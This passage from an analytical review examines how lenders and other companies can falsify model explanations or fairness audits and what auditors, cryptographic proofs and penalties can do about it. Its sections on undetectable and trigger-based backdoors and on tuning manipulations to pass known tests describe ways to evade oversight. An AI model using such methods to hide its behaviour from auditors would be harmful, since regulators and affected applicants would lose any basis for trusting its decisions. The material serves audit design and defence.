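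### When the manipulator knows the test

A test that catches 90% of manipulations may catch fewer once it is public, because researchers usually measure the catch rate on manipulations that were not designed to pass the test. In one search by Laberge and colleagues, the manipulator accepted only samples that the test would flag less than 10% of the time. At that catch rate, if the test had a 5% false-alarm rate and 5% of models were manipulated, fewer than one in ten flags would be correct.

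A manipulator can also prepare for a comparison of explanation methods. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes letting developers control during training how much explanations disagree. This has a legitimate purpose, because developers find conflicting explanations confusing. But a company could use the same idea to make a false explanation look consistent, and an auditor who rewards agreement gives it a reason to do so. The auditor then learns only that the company has passed the test, as with FRAUD-Detect, where a manipulator who knew the threshold could still hide part of the gap.

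Manipulation may be harder when it has to pass a test, even one the manipulator knows about, and an auditor can exploit this by varying the test's details. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) studied companies that send auditors a doctored sample of data to make a model look fair. For photographs of celebrities, the auditor compared the sample with the full data using descriptors, numerical summaries of each image produced by a neural network. In one setting, the only company to escape detection had optimised its sample against the same descriptors the auditor used. The study recommends testing both the raw data and a good set of descriptors.

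Selective reporting is harder to detect because the company doesn't have to alter anything. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* compared the size and realism of the changes suggested by selected and unselected explanations. Ordinary variation among explanations was often larger than the effect of selection, so the two groups were statistically indistinguishable. Even full access to the explanation procedure did not reliably help detect selection.

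In one of the paper's examples, a rejected woman could get the loan by changing her gender and raising her income, or by slightly changing her income, age and type of employment. The first explanation changes fewer features, but the second has a smaller total distance (1.025 against 1.044). A lender that chooses between these two criteria after seeing both explanations can give either one and truthfully report that it was the best.

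### Changes that no efficient test can find

Some changes to a model are provably undetectable by any practical test. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied backdoors, hidden mechanisms that let anyone with a secret key change a model's answer by altering the input very slightly. In their example, a bank hires an outside firm to train its loan model. The firm then sells applicants advice on changing the last digits of the amount they request so that the model always approves them.

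They proved that a dishonest trainer can add such a backdoor to any model without an auditor detecting it through queries alone. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the original and altered models differ. For some simple models, an auditor can't detect the backdoor even with access to the weights and training data. This stronger result covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and models built on random Fourier features, which apply a simple classifier to randomly chosen waves. In these cases, the trainer uses the agreed method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Both results assume that certain problems from cryptography and related fields are too hard for any efficient algorithm to solve.

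These theorems are about predictions for specially altered inputs. They don't prove that a lender can undetectably falsify the explanations of ordinary applications, and their definition of "undetectable" implies that an undetectable backdoor would not do so. If no efficient calculation on the weights can distinguish an altered model from an honestly trained one, then calculating a gradient can't either. So if honest training almost always produced a model whose gradients revealed gender, a model whose gradients hid it would be detectable. LIME and SHAP explanations would also be the same for both models, because these methods work by querying the model, and nobody with black-box access can find a query that the altered and honest versions answer differently.

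This argument helps only an auditor who knows what explanations honest training would have produced, which requires the lender's data and training method. Even then, the explanations from honestly trained copies of the model may vary too much for a comparison to be conclusive. For explanations of ordinary applications, the lack of a stable baseline is therefore a more immediate obstacle than cryptography.

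Backdoors could matter more for explanations that change only when a trigger is present. *Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning* (2024) describes models that give normal predictions and explanations on test data but a false explanation when the input contains a trigger, such as a small mark on an image. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger could examine thousands of ordinary files and find nothing. The theorems by Goldwasser and colleagues don't settle whether an auditor with the weights could find such a backdoor, because they concern backdoors that change the prediction, and this kind may change only the explanation.

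Goldwasser and colleagues also consider defences that don't depend on finding the backdoor. Because their white-box backdoors tamper only with the random numbers used in training, the client could supply those numbers and require proof that the trainer used them correctly. The trainer would need considerably more computation than for ordinary training. The defence also requires an agreed training method to check against, which doesn't exist if the client is paying for the trainer's expertise as well as computing power.

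## How the design of an audit changes the odds of detection

Even without a better statistical test, an auditor can improve the odds of catching a manipulation by getting more access to the model or keeping the company from knowing which answers matter. Most studies of audit design concern falsified answers, where a company gives the auditor different yes-or-no decisions from the ones it gives customers, and few concern falsified attributions. The results are still relevant to LIME and SHAP, which calculate attributions from such answers. They are much less relevant to gradient explanations, which an auditor who has the model's weights can calculate without asking the company anything.

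### What each kind of access reveals

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, compare black-box and white-box access with "outside-the-box" access, which covers source code, training data, documentation and the company's internal tests. An auditor with only black-box access can't study a system's input filters separately from the rest of the system. A lender using a filter against LIME and SHAP would benefit from that limit.

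*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every auditor should have at least black-box access because its results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. That guarantee fails if the company can tell an auditor from a customer, as a lender easily can when its regulator sends 400 applications on the same morning.

Even with more access, an auditor can miss some manipulation. According to *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026), an auditor who has both the code and the training data can detect that a company edited its model's parameters by hand, but one who can only query the model cannot. A company that trains many models and keeps the most flattering one is much less likely to be caught, because an auditor who reruns its code on its data gets the same model. To catch this, the auditor needs the code, the data and the company's preregistered plan for the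 model search.

Companies resist giving auditors deeper access to their models because they fear leaks. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run calculations on the company's servers without copying the weights, or work on site under confidentiality rules like those in financial auditing. But an auditor who uses the company's servers still has to trust that those servers hold the right model.

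### Two false answers in 400

Suppose an auditor sends a lender 400 applications, half from women, and fails any lender whose demographic parity gap exceeds a set tolerance. This lender's gap exceeds it by 0.01 because it approves too few women. Each false approval of a woman raises the women's approval rate by 1/200, or 0.005, so two false answers are enough to pass. In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) show that the minimum number of false answers is generally the excess gap times the number of people in the smaller group. The same arithmetic limits how closely a fair-looking substitute can match its original.

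To catch false answers, the auditor can plant canaries, which are queries whose true answers it already knows. If the company changes *m* of its *n* answers, the auditor has *k* canaries, and *q* is the probability that the company fails to recognise a canary, then

$$P(\text{detection})=1-\left(1-\frac{q\,m}{n}\right)^{k}$$

If the lender changes two of 400 answers and *q* = 0.8, each canary has a 0.4% chance of exposing the lender, and five together have a 2% chance. The auditor would need 173 canaries for an even chance. The risk to the lender grows with the number of false answers. Hiding an excess gap of 0.10 takes 20 false answers, which raises the chance of exposure with five canaries to 18%.

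The formula has no term for false alarms, because it assumes that the auditor knows what the company's model really answers. Godinot and colleagues suggest getting the answers from the company's public service or from crowdworkers. Crowdworkers can judge the right answer, but an honest model sometimes gives a wrong one. If a lender's model is correct for 80% of applicants and the auditor uses repayment records as canaries, an honest lender would fail at least one of five canaries 67% of the time. Past decisions are better evidence of what the model answers, but the lender has them on file. It can look up each audit query and answer truthfully wherever it finds a match, which would bring *q* close to zero.

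Canaries are harder to find when auditing explanations, because LIME and SHAP mostly query altered copies of applications, and nobody has received a decision on those copies. Canaries drawn from real decisions would never expose the filter described earlier, because it answers real applications with the biased model. An auditor could submit some of the more realistic copies as ordinary applications and use the decisions as canaries, but could not do this with copies that contain impossible values, such as 2.7 earlier loans.

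### Hiding which answers count

Godinot and colleagues propose that the company answer many more queries than the auditor will read. The two sides agree on a large set of cases. The company labels every case and sends the auditor a cryptographic digest that fixes the answers without revealing them. The auditor then draws a random sample and retrieves only those answers, using private information retrieval. For each answer, the auditor sends an encrypted list with a 1 at the position it wants and a 0 everywhere else. The company multiplies its table of answers by this list without being able to read it, and the auditor decrypts the result. Each retrieval from a 128-kibibyte table, which can hold about a million yes-or-no answers, takes about a millisecond once the preparation is done.

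The company no longer knows which answers to falsify, so it has to narrow the gap across the whole candidate set. It also needs a safety margin, since the random sample may happen to show a wider gap than the full set. Godinot and colleagues prove that the company passes with probability at least 1 − δ if it narrows the gap by the excess plus

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4/\delta)}{n_{\min}}}$$

where *n*_min is the number of people from the smaller group in the audited sample. They present the resulting number of changes as the effort that their method forces on a company. But the theorem shows only that this many changes are enough, and fewer may be enough too.

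The difference is large in their illustration, which has 2,000 candidate cases and 400 audited ones. The table assumes equal groups, approval rates near 50%, an excess gap of 0.01 and a tolerance wide enough for the margin. The passing rates marked "about" come from the standard formula for sampling error.

| False answers | Chance of passing the parity test | Chance that five canaries expose the company |
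|---|---|---|
| 2 of 400, audited cases known | 100% | 2% |
| None of 2,000, audited cases hidden | about 41% | 0% |
| 10 of 2,000, audited cases hidden | about 50% | 2% |
| 84 of 2,000, audited cases hidden | about 95% | 16% |
| 220 of 2,000, audited cases hidden | at least 95%, by the theorem | 37% |

Making the candidate set larger does not by itself make the canaries more likely to detect false answers. Detection depends on the share of answers that are false, and ten in 2,000 is the same share as two in 400. All of the improvement comes from the company's safety margin, so it depends on how sure the company wants to be of passing. A company willing to accept an even chance of passing runs no more risk of detection than before. An honest company with the same gap would pass 41% of the time, because 400 cases are too few to measure a gap to within 0.01.

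Godinot and colleagues also simulated companies that try to hide half of their gap. They used the Default Credit and COMPAS data and HateDay, a collection of tweets for detecting hate speech. The audited sample was half of the candidate set. The table shows the probability of detection with 50 canaries.

| Data and groups | Gap | Smaller group's share | Audited cases known | Audited cases hidden |
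|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 0.164 | 34% | 67.9% | 90.0% |
| COMPAS, gender | 0.148 | 19% | 44.0% | 68.4% |
| Default Credit, gender | 0.028 | 40% | 20.2% | 36.4% |
| Default Credit, age | 0.027 | 37% | 18.3% | 32.9% |
| Default Credit, education | 0.044 | 18% | 14.8% | 27.2% |
| Default Credit, marriage | 0.009 | 46% | 8.0% | 15.3% |
| HateDay, language | 0.008 | 8% | 1.5% | 2.8% |

Hiding the cases nearly doubles most of these figures, but largely because of how the comparison was set up. In all seven settings, the theorem's safety margin was wider than the gap the auditor would tolerate, so no company could reach the theorem's target. Godinot and colleagues assumed that a company in this position would erase its gap completely. They therefore compared a company that erases half its gap with one that erases all of it, and erasing all of it takes twice the share of false answers.

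A shrewder company would falsify fewer answers. For race in COMPAS, the same sampling-error formula suggests that about 94 false answers, rather than the 156 Godinot and colleagues counted, would give the company the 80% chance of passing that they assumed it wanted. With 94, the 50 canaries would expose the company about 75% of the time, compared with 68% when it knows which cases are audited and 90% in the published result.

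Hiding the cases also lets the auditor look for canaries after the company has fixed its answers, for instance among people in the candidate set who complain later. The company can't recognise these canaries when it fixes its answers because they don't exist yet. The figures above don't include this advantage.

A hidden audit of explanations works only if the company can't falsify its answers to every query of the relevant kind. If the candidate queries include the unrealistic copies of inputs that LIME generates, the company can give harmless answers to all of them without knowing which ones the auditor will read. Hidden audits would better suit methods such as Rule of Thumb, which explains a model from its decisions on real cases.

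### Why small groups are easy to cheat

The HateDay result is poor partly because the gap is tiny, but more because one group is small. The marriage gap in the credit data is about as small, yet the hidden audit caught the company there 15.3% of the time. In HateDay the smaller group makes up 8% of the cases, so erasing the gap takes only 26 false answers among 36,450. About four of 50 randomly drawn canaries would come from that group.

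Godinot and colleagues recommend drawing the audited sample more evenly from the groups, and the auditor could do the same with the canaries. With 25 canaries from each language group, the chance of detection in HateDay would rise from 2.8% to about 16%. Falsifying answers in the larger group instead would not help the company avoid detection, because it would have to falsify 11 times as many answers and each canary there would be just as likely to reveal one.

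### Keeping the auditor's knowledge private

Auditors often know something about what a model should answer, even without canaries. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025), an auditor uses this knowledge to define a set of plausible models and rejects any company whose answers fall outside it. A company that knows the set can always pass by answering with a model that is both plausible and fair. Such a model must exist, because otherwise the auditor would already know that the company was unfair and wouldn't need an audit. A public benchmark dataset is therefore a poor basis for an audit, since the company can see it too.

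Garcia Bourrée and colleagues suggest that the auditor privately collect labelled cases and count how many of the company's answers disagree with the labels. A company that makes its answers fairer usually has to make some of them less accurate, and too many errors reveal the manipulation. They tested this on US employment records and celebrity photographs, simulating the manipulation with several standard methods for making a model fairer. Depending on the data and method, a company could hide fairness gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points.

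Checking more labelled cases eliminated the gap that a company could hide in only one of the four settings shown. In that setting, the task was to recognise whether a celebrity was smiling, and the gap shrank to zero as the auditor's sample grew towards 5,000. Competent models differ little on such an easy task, so the auditor can set a strict limit on errors. In the other three settings, a company could still hide some of the gap however many cases the auditor checked.

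Lending resembles the harder settings, because nobody can predict repayment very accurately. The test would even make the toy lender's false answers look more plausible than its true ones, because its fair-looking substitute was right about 84 of 100 applicants and its real model about 80. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove a related result for their simplified model of an audit, in which the auditor has no chance of detecting the manipulation if the labels themselves show no gap between the groups.

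The theory assumes that an honest company never fails the test. In the experiments, however, the limit on errors was the error rate of the best model the researchers had trained. An honest company with a slightly worse model would exceed that limit, so a real auditor would have to loosen it, and more manipulation would go undetected.

### When the company supplies the sample

Some auditors rely on a sample of records that the company selects instead of sending queries. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* tested how well a supervisor with the full dataset could spot altered samples. It measured unfairness by dividing the approval rate of the less favoured group by that of the other. In the US, a ratio below 0.8 is often treated as a warning sign.

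On Adult Income, where the true ratio was 0.30, the best sample to pass all seven statistical tests had a ratio of 0.54 when it contained 10% of the records and 0.42 when it contained 20%. On records of public health coverage, the ratio could rise from 0.32 to 0.35 in the smaller sample and not at all in the larger one. But on three of the seven datasets, some samples reached 0.8 undetected at both sizes. Two of those datasets started at 0.67 and 0.69, so their samples needed little alteration.

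Combining tests caught more altered samples, because those that passed tests based on one measure of distance often failed tests based on another. But it also produces more false alarms: if each test wrongly flags 5% of honest samples, seven independent tests would together flag about 30%, so the auditor would need to set a lower false-alarm rate for each test. An auditor could run the same kind of check on the sample of past applicants that SHAP uses as its reference, though these experiments altered samples to change approval rates, not attributions.

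### What a finite audit leaves open

A company can also answer every audit query truthfully and then deploy a different model that agrees with those answers. By the earlier bound from Verma and colleagues, it can widen the gap by at least (*N* − *B*)/*s*_max, where *B* is the number of people the auditor checks and *s*_max is the size of the larger group. *N* is the number of rejected members of the favoured group plus the number of approved members of the other, since reversing any of these decisions would widen the gap.

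The earlier lender had 2,000 male and 1,000 female applicants, and approved 1,000 of the men and 330 of the women. Reversing any of the 1,000 rejections of men or 330 approvals of women would widen the gap, so *N* is 1,330. If the auditor checks the 400 most useful people to check, the gap can still grow by (1,330 − 400)/2,000, or 46.5 percentage points, on top of the original 17. If the auditor picks 400 people at random, the gap can grow by more.

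The bound assumes a company that can deploy any model and wants the widest possible gap. In the example, the best audit covers all 330 approved women and 70 of the rejected men. To widen the gap by 46.5 points, the lender would have to approve the other 930 rejected men, which no profitable lender would do because its own model had classified them all as bad risks.

Ordinary models are also less flexible than the bound assumes. When Verma and colleagues limited the company to logistic regression on the COMPAS data, it could hardly widen the gap once the auditor had checked about 50 people. A logistic regression has one weight per input, so 50 fixed answers leave it little freedom. On student records, both logistic regressions and neural networks stayed below the bound. But an auditor can't count on a model's inflexibility, because a company can override individual decisions without retraining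 its model, as Godinot and colleagues point out.

Flexibility also limits how much an auditor can gain by choosing queries carefully. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) proved in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* that if a company's models can fit any data, no method of choosing queries estimates the parity gap better than random sampling. Their experiments with models of increasing capacity confirmed that more flexible models are harder to audit.

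### Checking explanations from outside

*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) is a theoretical study of audits in which customers pool the decisions and explanations they received. Each explanation amounts to a simple rule that should hold for people similar to the recipient. If a woman's explanation implies that more income would have got her the loan, the group can check whether similar women with more income got loans.

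This kind of audit works only if the pool contains enough similar people. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of cases needed grows roughly in inverse proportion to the share of people each explanation covers. An explanation that covers 1% of applicants applies to about 30 people in a pool of 3,000, but if it covers only one applicant in 100,000, finding 30 such people requires a pool of about three million.

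An explanation may cover a very small share of the population when a model has many inputs. In an artificial example with *d* inputs, a linear explanation must either be wrong for at least a sixth of the people it covers or cover at most 3^(1−*d*) of the population. With 20 inputs, that is about one person in 1.2 billion. The framework covers gradient explanations and LIME but not SHAP, which does not define a region where its explanation should hold. An explanation can match the model's decisions and pass the check but still mislead.

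The limit applies to people who can only collect decisions the company has already made. An auditor who can choose queries can create as many similar applicants as needed, though the company may then recognise them as artificial. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that only an auditor with more access to the model can resolve the problem.

### Proving which model made the decision

Cryptography offers a way to check the model without revealing it. In *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025), the lender publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes the model's weights without disclosing them. For each applicant, the lender then returns a decision, a LIME explanation and a zero-knowledge proof that both came from the committed model. The proof reveals nothing else about the weights.

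If the auditor and customers check their proofs against the same commitment, the lender can't show one model to the auditor and use another for customers. It also can't switch models after the audit, which is the manipulation behind Verma and colleagues' bound. A lender that updates its model every month would have to publish a new commitment each time, and the auditor would have to decide whether to repeat the audit.

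The system also stops the lender from running LIME repeatedly until gender no longer appears in the explanation. The lender commits to a secret random number in advance, the applicant supplies another, and the two numbers together determine LIME's altered copies. The commitment can also fix LIME's other settings, though the lender could still choose settings that make its model look better before committing.

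Producing a proof took up to a minute and a half on a server with 64 processors, and checking it took about a tenth of a second. A version that explains the nearest point where the decision changes took almost five minutes. The models were very small, either networks with two layers of 16 units or sets of five to six decision trees. Rounding the networks' weights for the proof also lowered accuracy by about 1%, so an honest lender might lose as much accuracy by proving its explanations as some manipulators lose by falsifying theirs. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues consider such cryptographic methods intrusive and technically restrictive, and note that they have yet to be adopted.

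Yadav and colleagues built their system only for LIME, but zero-knowledge proofs can in principle cover any calculation that a computer can check efficiently, including gradients and sampled SHAP values. *ZK-Value* (2026) certifies Shapley values that score training examples rather than the inputs to a prediction.

A valid proof shows only that the lender calculated the explanation correctly. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't stop a company from training a model to give innocuous explanations for biased decisions. A network that had learned to treat LIME's altered copies of an application differently from real applications would pass, because the harmless explanation would be LIME's correct output for that network. Ruling this out would also require the lender to prove how it trained the model and the regulator to specify which training objectives it allows.

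## Whether the costs deter manipulation in practice

Regulators don't need to catch every false explanation if companies expect manipulation to cost more than it earns. The argument that companies already have reason to expect this rests on five premises:

1. Manipulation has costs that the model's owner cannot avoid.
2. An auditor can see those costs or the traces they leave.
3. Someone looks.
4. The direct costs and the expected penalty together exceed the gain.
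5. The owner has no cheaper way to deceive.

### Costs that a lender can avoid or hide

Retraining a model to give misleading explanations usually makes it somewhat less accurate, but a lender can avoid that loss by giving its regulator a fair-looking substitute model. The need for secrecy is harder to avoid, though keeping the secret takes little effort if a single analyst can do the work.

Auditors also have trouble telling whether manipulation has made a model less accurate, since they usually don't know how accurate it was before. An auditor with the code and training data can do much better, but auditors rarely get these by default. *Adversarial Multiplicity* maps 54 laws, guidance documents and standards, along with 11 court rulings, that cover models used in areas such as lending, insurance, hiring and bail. The rules in every area require some documentation, but few require more.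 In most areas, a regulator or court can ask for test queries, training data or code, so what an auditor sees depends largely on whether someone asks.

### Whether anyone looks

A regulator may never use its right to inspect a model. Diakopoulos notes in *Auditing AI Behavior* (2026) that outside auditors can examine a system before release only if the company invites them or the law requires it. An audit also produces only information, and a regulator, a court or the public must then act on it.

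Sometimes only the person who received a decision has a reason to question it. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her creditworthiness insufficient. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good. She complained to the data protection authority, and after several rounds of proceedings an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, by failing to explain the assessment. She then had to ask another court to enforce that decision, and that court referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

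Few people would go to that trouble over a €10 contract. The customer also knew that something was missing, because Dun & Bradstreet had not given her an adequate explanation. Someone who receives a plausible but false explanation has no such warning.

If a regulator checks only the factors that a lender reports, the lender can avoid a check on gender by leaving it out of the report. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) finds that an auditor with a fixed budget can remove the incentive to leave factors out by reserving a small share of its checks for factors chosen without regard to the report.

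Suppose a lender's model has 40 inputs and the regulator can check only ten. If it picks two of the ten at random from all 40, an input that the lender has left out of its report has at least a 5% chance of being checked. If discovery would cost the lender €25 million, the expected loss is at least €1.25 million, and the regulator still checks only ten inputs. The regulator can check gender every time, so random checks matter more for inputs it might not think of, such as a postcode that stands in for ethnicity.

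The evidence for this design comes from tests of five language models on four benchmarks, so it applies only indirectly to companies. The models did not reliably infer the incentives, but they responded once someone explained the rule. A regulator might likewise make random checks more effective by announcing that it conducts them.

### When the penalty outweighs the gain

A lender that cares only about money will refrain from manipulation if

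$$G < C + pL$$

where *G* is the gain from manipulation, *C* is its direct cost, *p* is the probability that the lender is caught and punished, and *L* is the resulting loss, including fines and lost business.

The figures in this example are invented. A lender's model penalises women. Hiding the problem saves the lender the €2 million it would cost to rebuild the model and compensate past applicants. Retraining the model to hide its use of gender takes €150,000 of staff time and costs €450,000 in worse lending decisions, so *C* is €0.6 million. Punishment would cost the lender €10 million. The regulator examines one lender in ten, flags 60% of the manipulated models it examines, and can prove its case in half of those. The probability of punishment is therefore 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 3%.

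The expected cost is €0.6 million plus 3% of €10 million, or €0.9 million. Since this is less than €2 million, manipulation pays. The table shows what would change the result.

| Situation | Direct cost | Probability of punishment | Loss if punished | Total expected cost | Does it deter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | €0.6m | 3% | €10m | €0.9m | No |
| The test catches every manipulated model | €0.6m | 5% | €10m | €1.1m | No |
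| The regulator examines half of all lenders | €0.6m | 15% | €10m | €2.1m | Yes |
| The loss is five times larger | €0.6m | 3% | €50m | €2.1m | Yes |
| The regulator examines half of all lenders, and the lender files a false report instead of retraining | €0.02m | 15% | €10m | €1.52m | No |

Even a perfect test would do little to deter manipulation here, because the regulator examines few lenders and can prove only half of its cases. Examining five times as many lenders deters retraining, but a lender can then switch to a false report, which costs it only €20,000. The regulator has to make the cheapest available deception unprofitable, so a large loss of accuracy from one method deters little if another method avoids that loss.

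Mistaken punishments weaken deterrence further. If an honest lender has a 1% chance of being wrongly punished, manipulation raises the risk of punishment in the first row by only 2 percentage points, and the extra expected penalty falls from €0.3 million to €0.2 million. The condition also treats the lender as a single decision-maker, but a manager who orders the manipulation might collect a bonus this year and leave before the audit.

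Damage to reputation can add to the loss from being caught, but only in a lasting relationship. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that an explanation provider has an incentive to be truthful if a falsehood would make others trust it less in later dealings, but may have none in a one-off exchange. For example, a lender may deal with the same regulator for decades but with a rejected applicant only once.

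### What European law requires and punishes

In 2022, Bordt and colleagues found it unclear how far the GDPR required explanations, and expected the Court of Justice would have to decide. The Court did so in the Dun & Bradstreet case on 27 February 2025. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (CJEU, 2025), a company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used and how. Sending the algorithm is not enough. The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people how much different data would have changed the result.

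The words "actually applied" make it hard to defend using a substitute model that gives the applicant a false account of the decision. It is less clear whether they rule out the tax trick, because the bank does apply the manipulated formula. But an answer to the Court's question about different data could expose the trick. If the bank had to tell a rejected woman how a man with the same finances would have fared, the large attribution to taxes would not help it. However, the Court left some choice over which variations to describe, and a bank that wanted to hide the manipulation would prefer to describe changes in income.

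The ruling also limits companies' use of trade secrets to withhold information. A company that considers the information secret must give it to the data protection authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see. This gives an official a chance to compare the explanation with the model, though the official may lack the time or skill to do so.

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* also gives people seriously affected by a decision based on certain high-risk systems the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The GDPR provision on automated decisions covers only those made without human involvement. But according to *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for companies that use AI, the newer right also applies when a person makes the final decision using the system's output.

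It is unclear whether a rejected borrower can already use this right under Article 86. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including those for credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. But the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 did not change, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, and Article 86 is in a different chapter from the main duties for high-risk systems. Older systems may escape those duties for longer, because a system already on the market before the new deadline comes under them only if someone substantially modifies it, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The European Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR, and these were still under negotiation in mid-2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

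The maximum penalties are large. Article 83 of the GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for violating people's rights to information about their data. The AI Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, apply only to practices the Act bans outright. The guide to Article 86 puts violations of the explanation right in a lower band of up to €15 million or 3%, but Article 99, which sets the fines, does not list Article 86 among the duties in that band. A more certain risk for a manipulator is the Act's separate fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover for giving authorities misleading information in reply to a request. EY notes that authorities can also order a company to withdraw a system.

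These maximums limit how much a lender can be fined for manipulation, but they don't determine the probability of a fine. In the invented example, even a €20 million loss at a 3% probability would add only €0.6 million to the expected cost, and manipulation would still be profitable.

### How Meta responded to regulators' searches

The best-documented example of a company adapting to a regulator's test involves Meta's Ad Library, a public database for searching advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, rather than attribution explanations. Reuters described internal Meta documents about the library in a December 2025 investigation, republished by Carrier Management (2025). In 2024 Japanese regulators were using the library to look for fraudulent advertisements, and Meta feared that Japan would make it verify every advertiser's identity.

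Meta staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used to find scams. They ran these searches repeatedly and deleted the advertisements that looked fraudulent. Eventually they found fewer than 100 in a week, and none on the last four days. A prominent legislator said publicly that fraudulent advertisements were decreasing, and Japan did not introduce the requirement. The company then used the method in other countries and built lists of keywords that regulators there might search for.

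Meta denies that this was misleading. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that the company removed the advertisements from its platforms as well as from the library, so fewer scams in the searches meant fewer scams overall. He also said that user reports of scams had fallen by half in a year. Stone's first point distinguishes this case from a falsified explanation, which leaves the biased model unchanged. But a regulator who used the searches to estimate how many scams remained would have underestimated the number, because Meta had cleaned up the searched advertisements more thoroughly than the rest.

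The documents also suggest why Meta preferred this method. Meta estimated that verifying all advertisers worldwide would cost about $2 billion and could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%, or about $7.9 billion a year based on its 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion. In Japan, the searches were visible, the clean-up was cheap, and the law did not yet require verification.

Taiwan made resistance much more expensive by telling Meta it would be fined $180,000 for every scam advertisement from an unverified advertiser. Staff calculated that the fines would exceed Meta's profit in Taiwan, and the company rushed to verify advertisers before the deadline. Meta estimated that advertisements that broke its rules on false advertising or banned products brought in about $342 million a year there. It would have taken 1,900 fines to cancel that revenue, so Taiwan would have needed to catch only a small fraction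 of the offending advertisements. In 2025, Taiwan fined Meta about $590,000 for four violations.

This fits the deterrence condition, but it is only one company's behaviour, and several things differed between the two places. Complying in Taiwan was fairly cheap, because Meta recovered much of the lost revenue when its systems showed many of the blocked advertisements to users in other countries. Taiwan could also check compliance easily, because it had its own AI system for scanning advertisements and a website where citizens could report fraud. A regulator can readily check whether an advertiser has shown identification, but one who suspects a falsified attribution may spend weeks establishing what the model does.

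In this case, the public learned of the manipulation from leaked internal documents, after the searches had given a reassuring result.

### Why there is no documented case of a falsified attribution

Studies of these attacks use laboratory models and hypothetical banks. None of those discussed above names a company caught falsifying the attribution explanations of a model in use. Godinot and colleagues list real cases of interference with audits and research, but none involves falsified attribution explanations. Facebook's algorithm changed without notice during a 2020 study of polarisation. Other researchers waited repeatedly for promised data, never received data that a company was required to share, or received data with errors that undermined their published work.

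The lack of a known case is weak evidence that manipulation is rare. Suppose ten lenders falsify their explanations, and each independently has a 1% chance per year of being publicly exposed. The chance that none is exposed in five years is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. Exposure may be even less likely if companies can pass off falsified explanations as poor ones.

The lack of cases could also mean that companies have had little reason to manipulate explanations. Until recently, few laws gave anyone a clear right to an explanation, and a company that doesn't have to explain its model has no need to falsify an attribution. Even where companies must give explanations, withholding information may be easier than inventing it. Dun & Bradstreet gave an inadequate explanation, and Meta advised staff in an internal strategy to keep asking regulators for more time, neither of which requires altering a model.

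A company that has to answer can also choose its most flattering explanation, or choose a model that gives the result it wants. To measure how much freedom this second choice gives, *Adversarial Multiplicity* trained thousands of credit models and kept those that scored within 1% of the best one. For 12.8% of applicants for home-equity loans, at least one of these models reversed the best model's decision. In the smaller German Credit data, the share was 48.5%. Requiring the models to do well on several measures, including one for fairness between groups, reduced these shares to 9.3% and 35.0%.

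These figures concern decisions, but an owner could search for a flattering explanation in the same way. In a medical data example from Bordt and colleagues, a linear model and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations differed for a patient for whom both gave the same prediction.

*Adversarial Multiplicity* concludes that current rules deter outright fabrication, because false statements can bring penalties, but would not catch a company that describes its choice of model vaguely. None of the areas it covers requires companies to register in advance how they will choose a model, although some researchers do so voluntarily. The law may therefore deter the crudest falsehoods but still let a company get much the same result through its choice of model. For models that companies update often, the paper recommends keeping dated versions so that a court can examine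 the one that made the disputed decision.

### Whether an explanation can serve as proof

If lost accuracy, effort and the risk of detection don't reliably deter manipulation, a regulator has to decide how much to believe an explanation from a company with an interest in the result. Anders and colleagues conclude that widely used explanation methods "should not be used as proof" that a decision process is fair. They support this with a theorem showing that two models can make the same decisions on all real data and still have very different explanations.

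The theorem covers three particular explanation methods, so Popoola and Sheppard overstate it when they describe it as showing that no method of explaining a finished model can reliably distinguish fair models from unfair ones. Anders and colleagues also show that their projected explanations are identical for the original and manipulated models. They would have had little reason to develop a more robust explanation if they thought an auditor could learn nothing from explanations.

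Bordt and colleagues raise a broader objection that applies even if nobody tampers with a model. They distinguish cooperative situations, such as a developer looking for errors, from adversarial ones, such as a bank facing a customer who suspects discrimination. In the adversarial case, the bank chooses the explanation method, its settings, the reference data and the model. Each choice can be defensible, and a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision that an outsider could check the explanation against. On the German Credit data, they found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each person.

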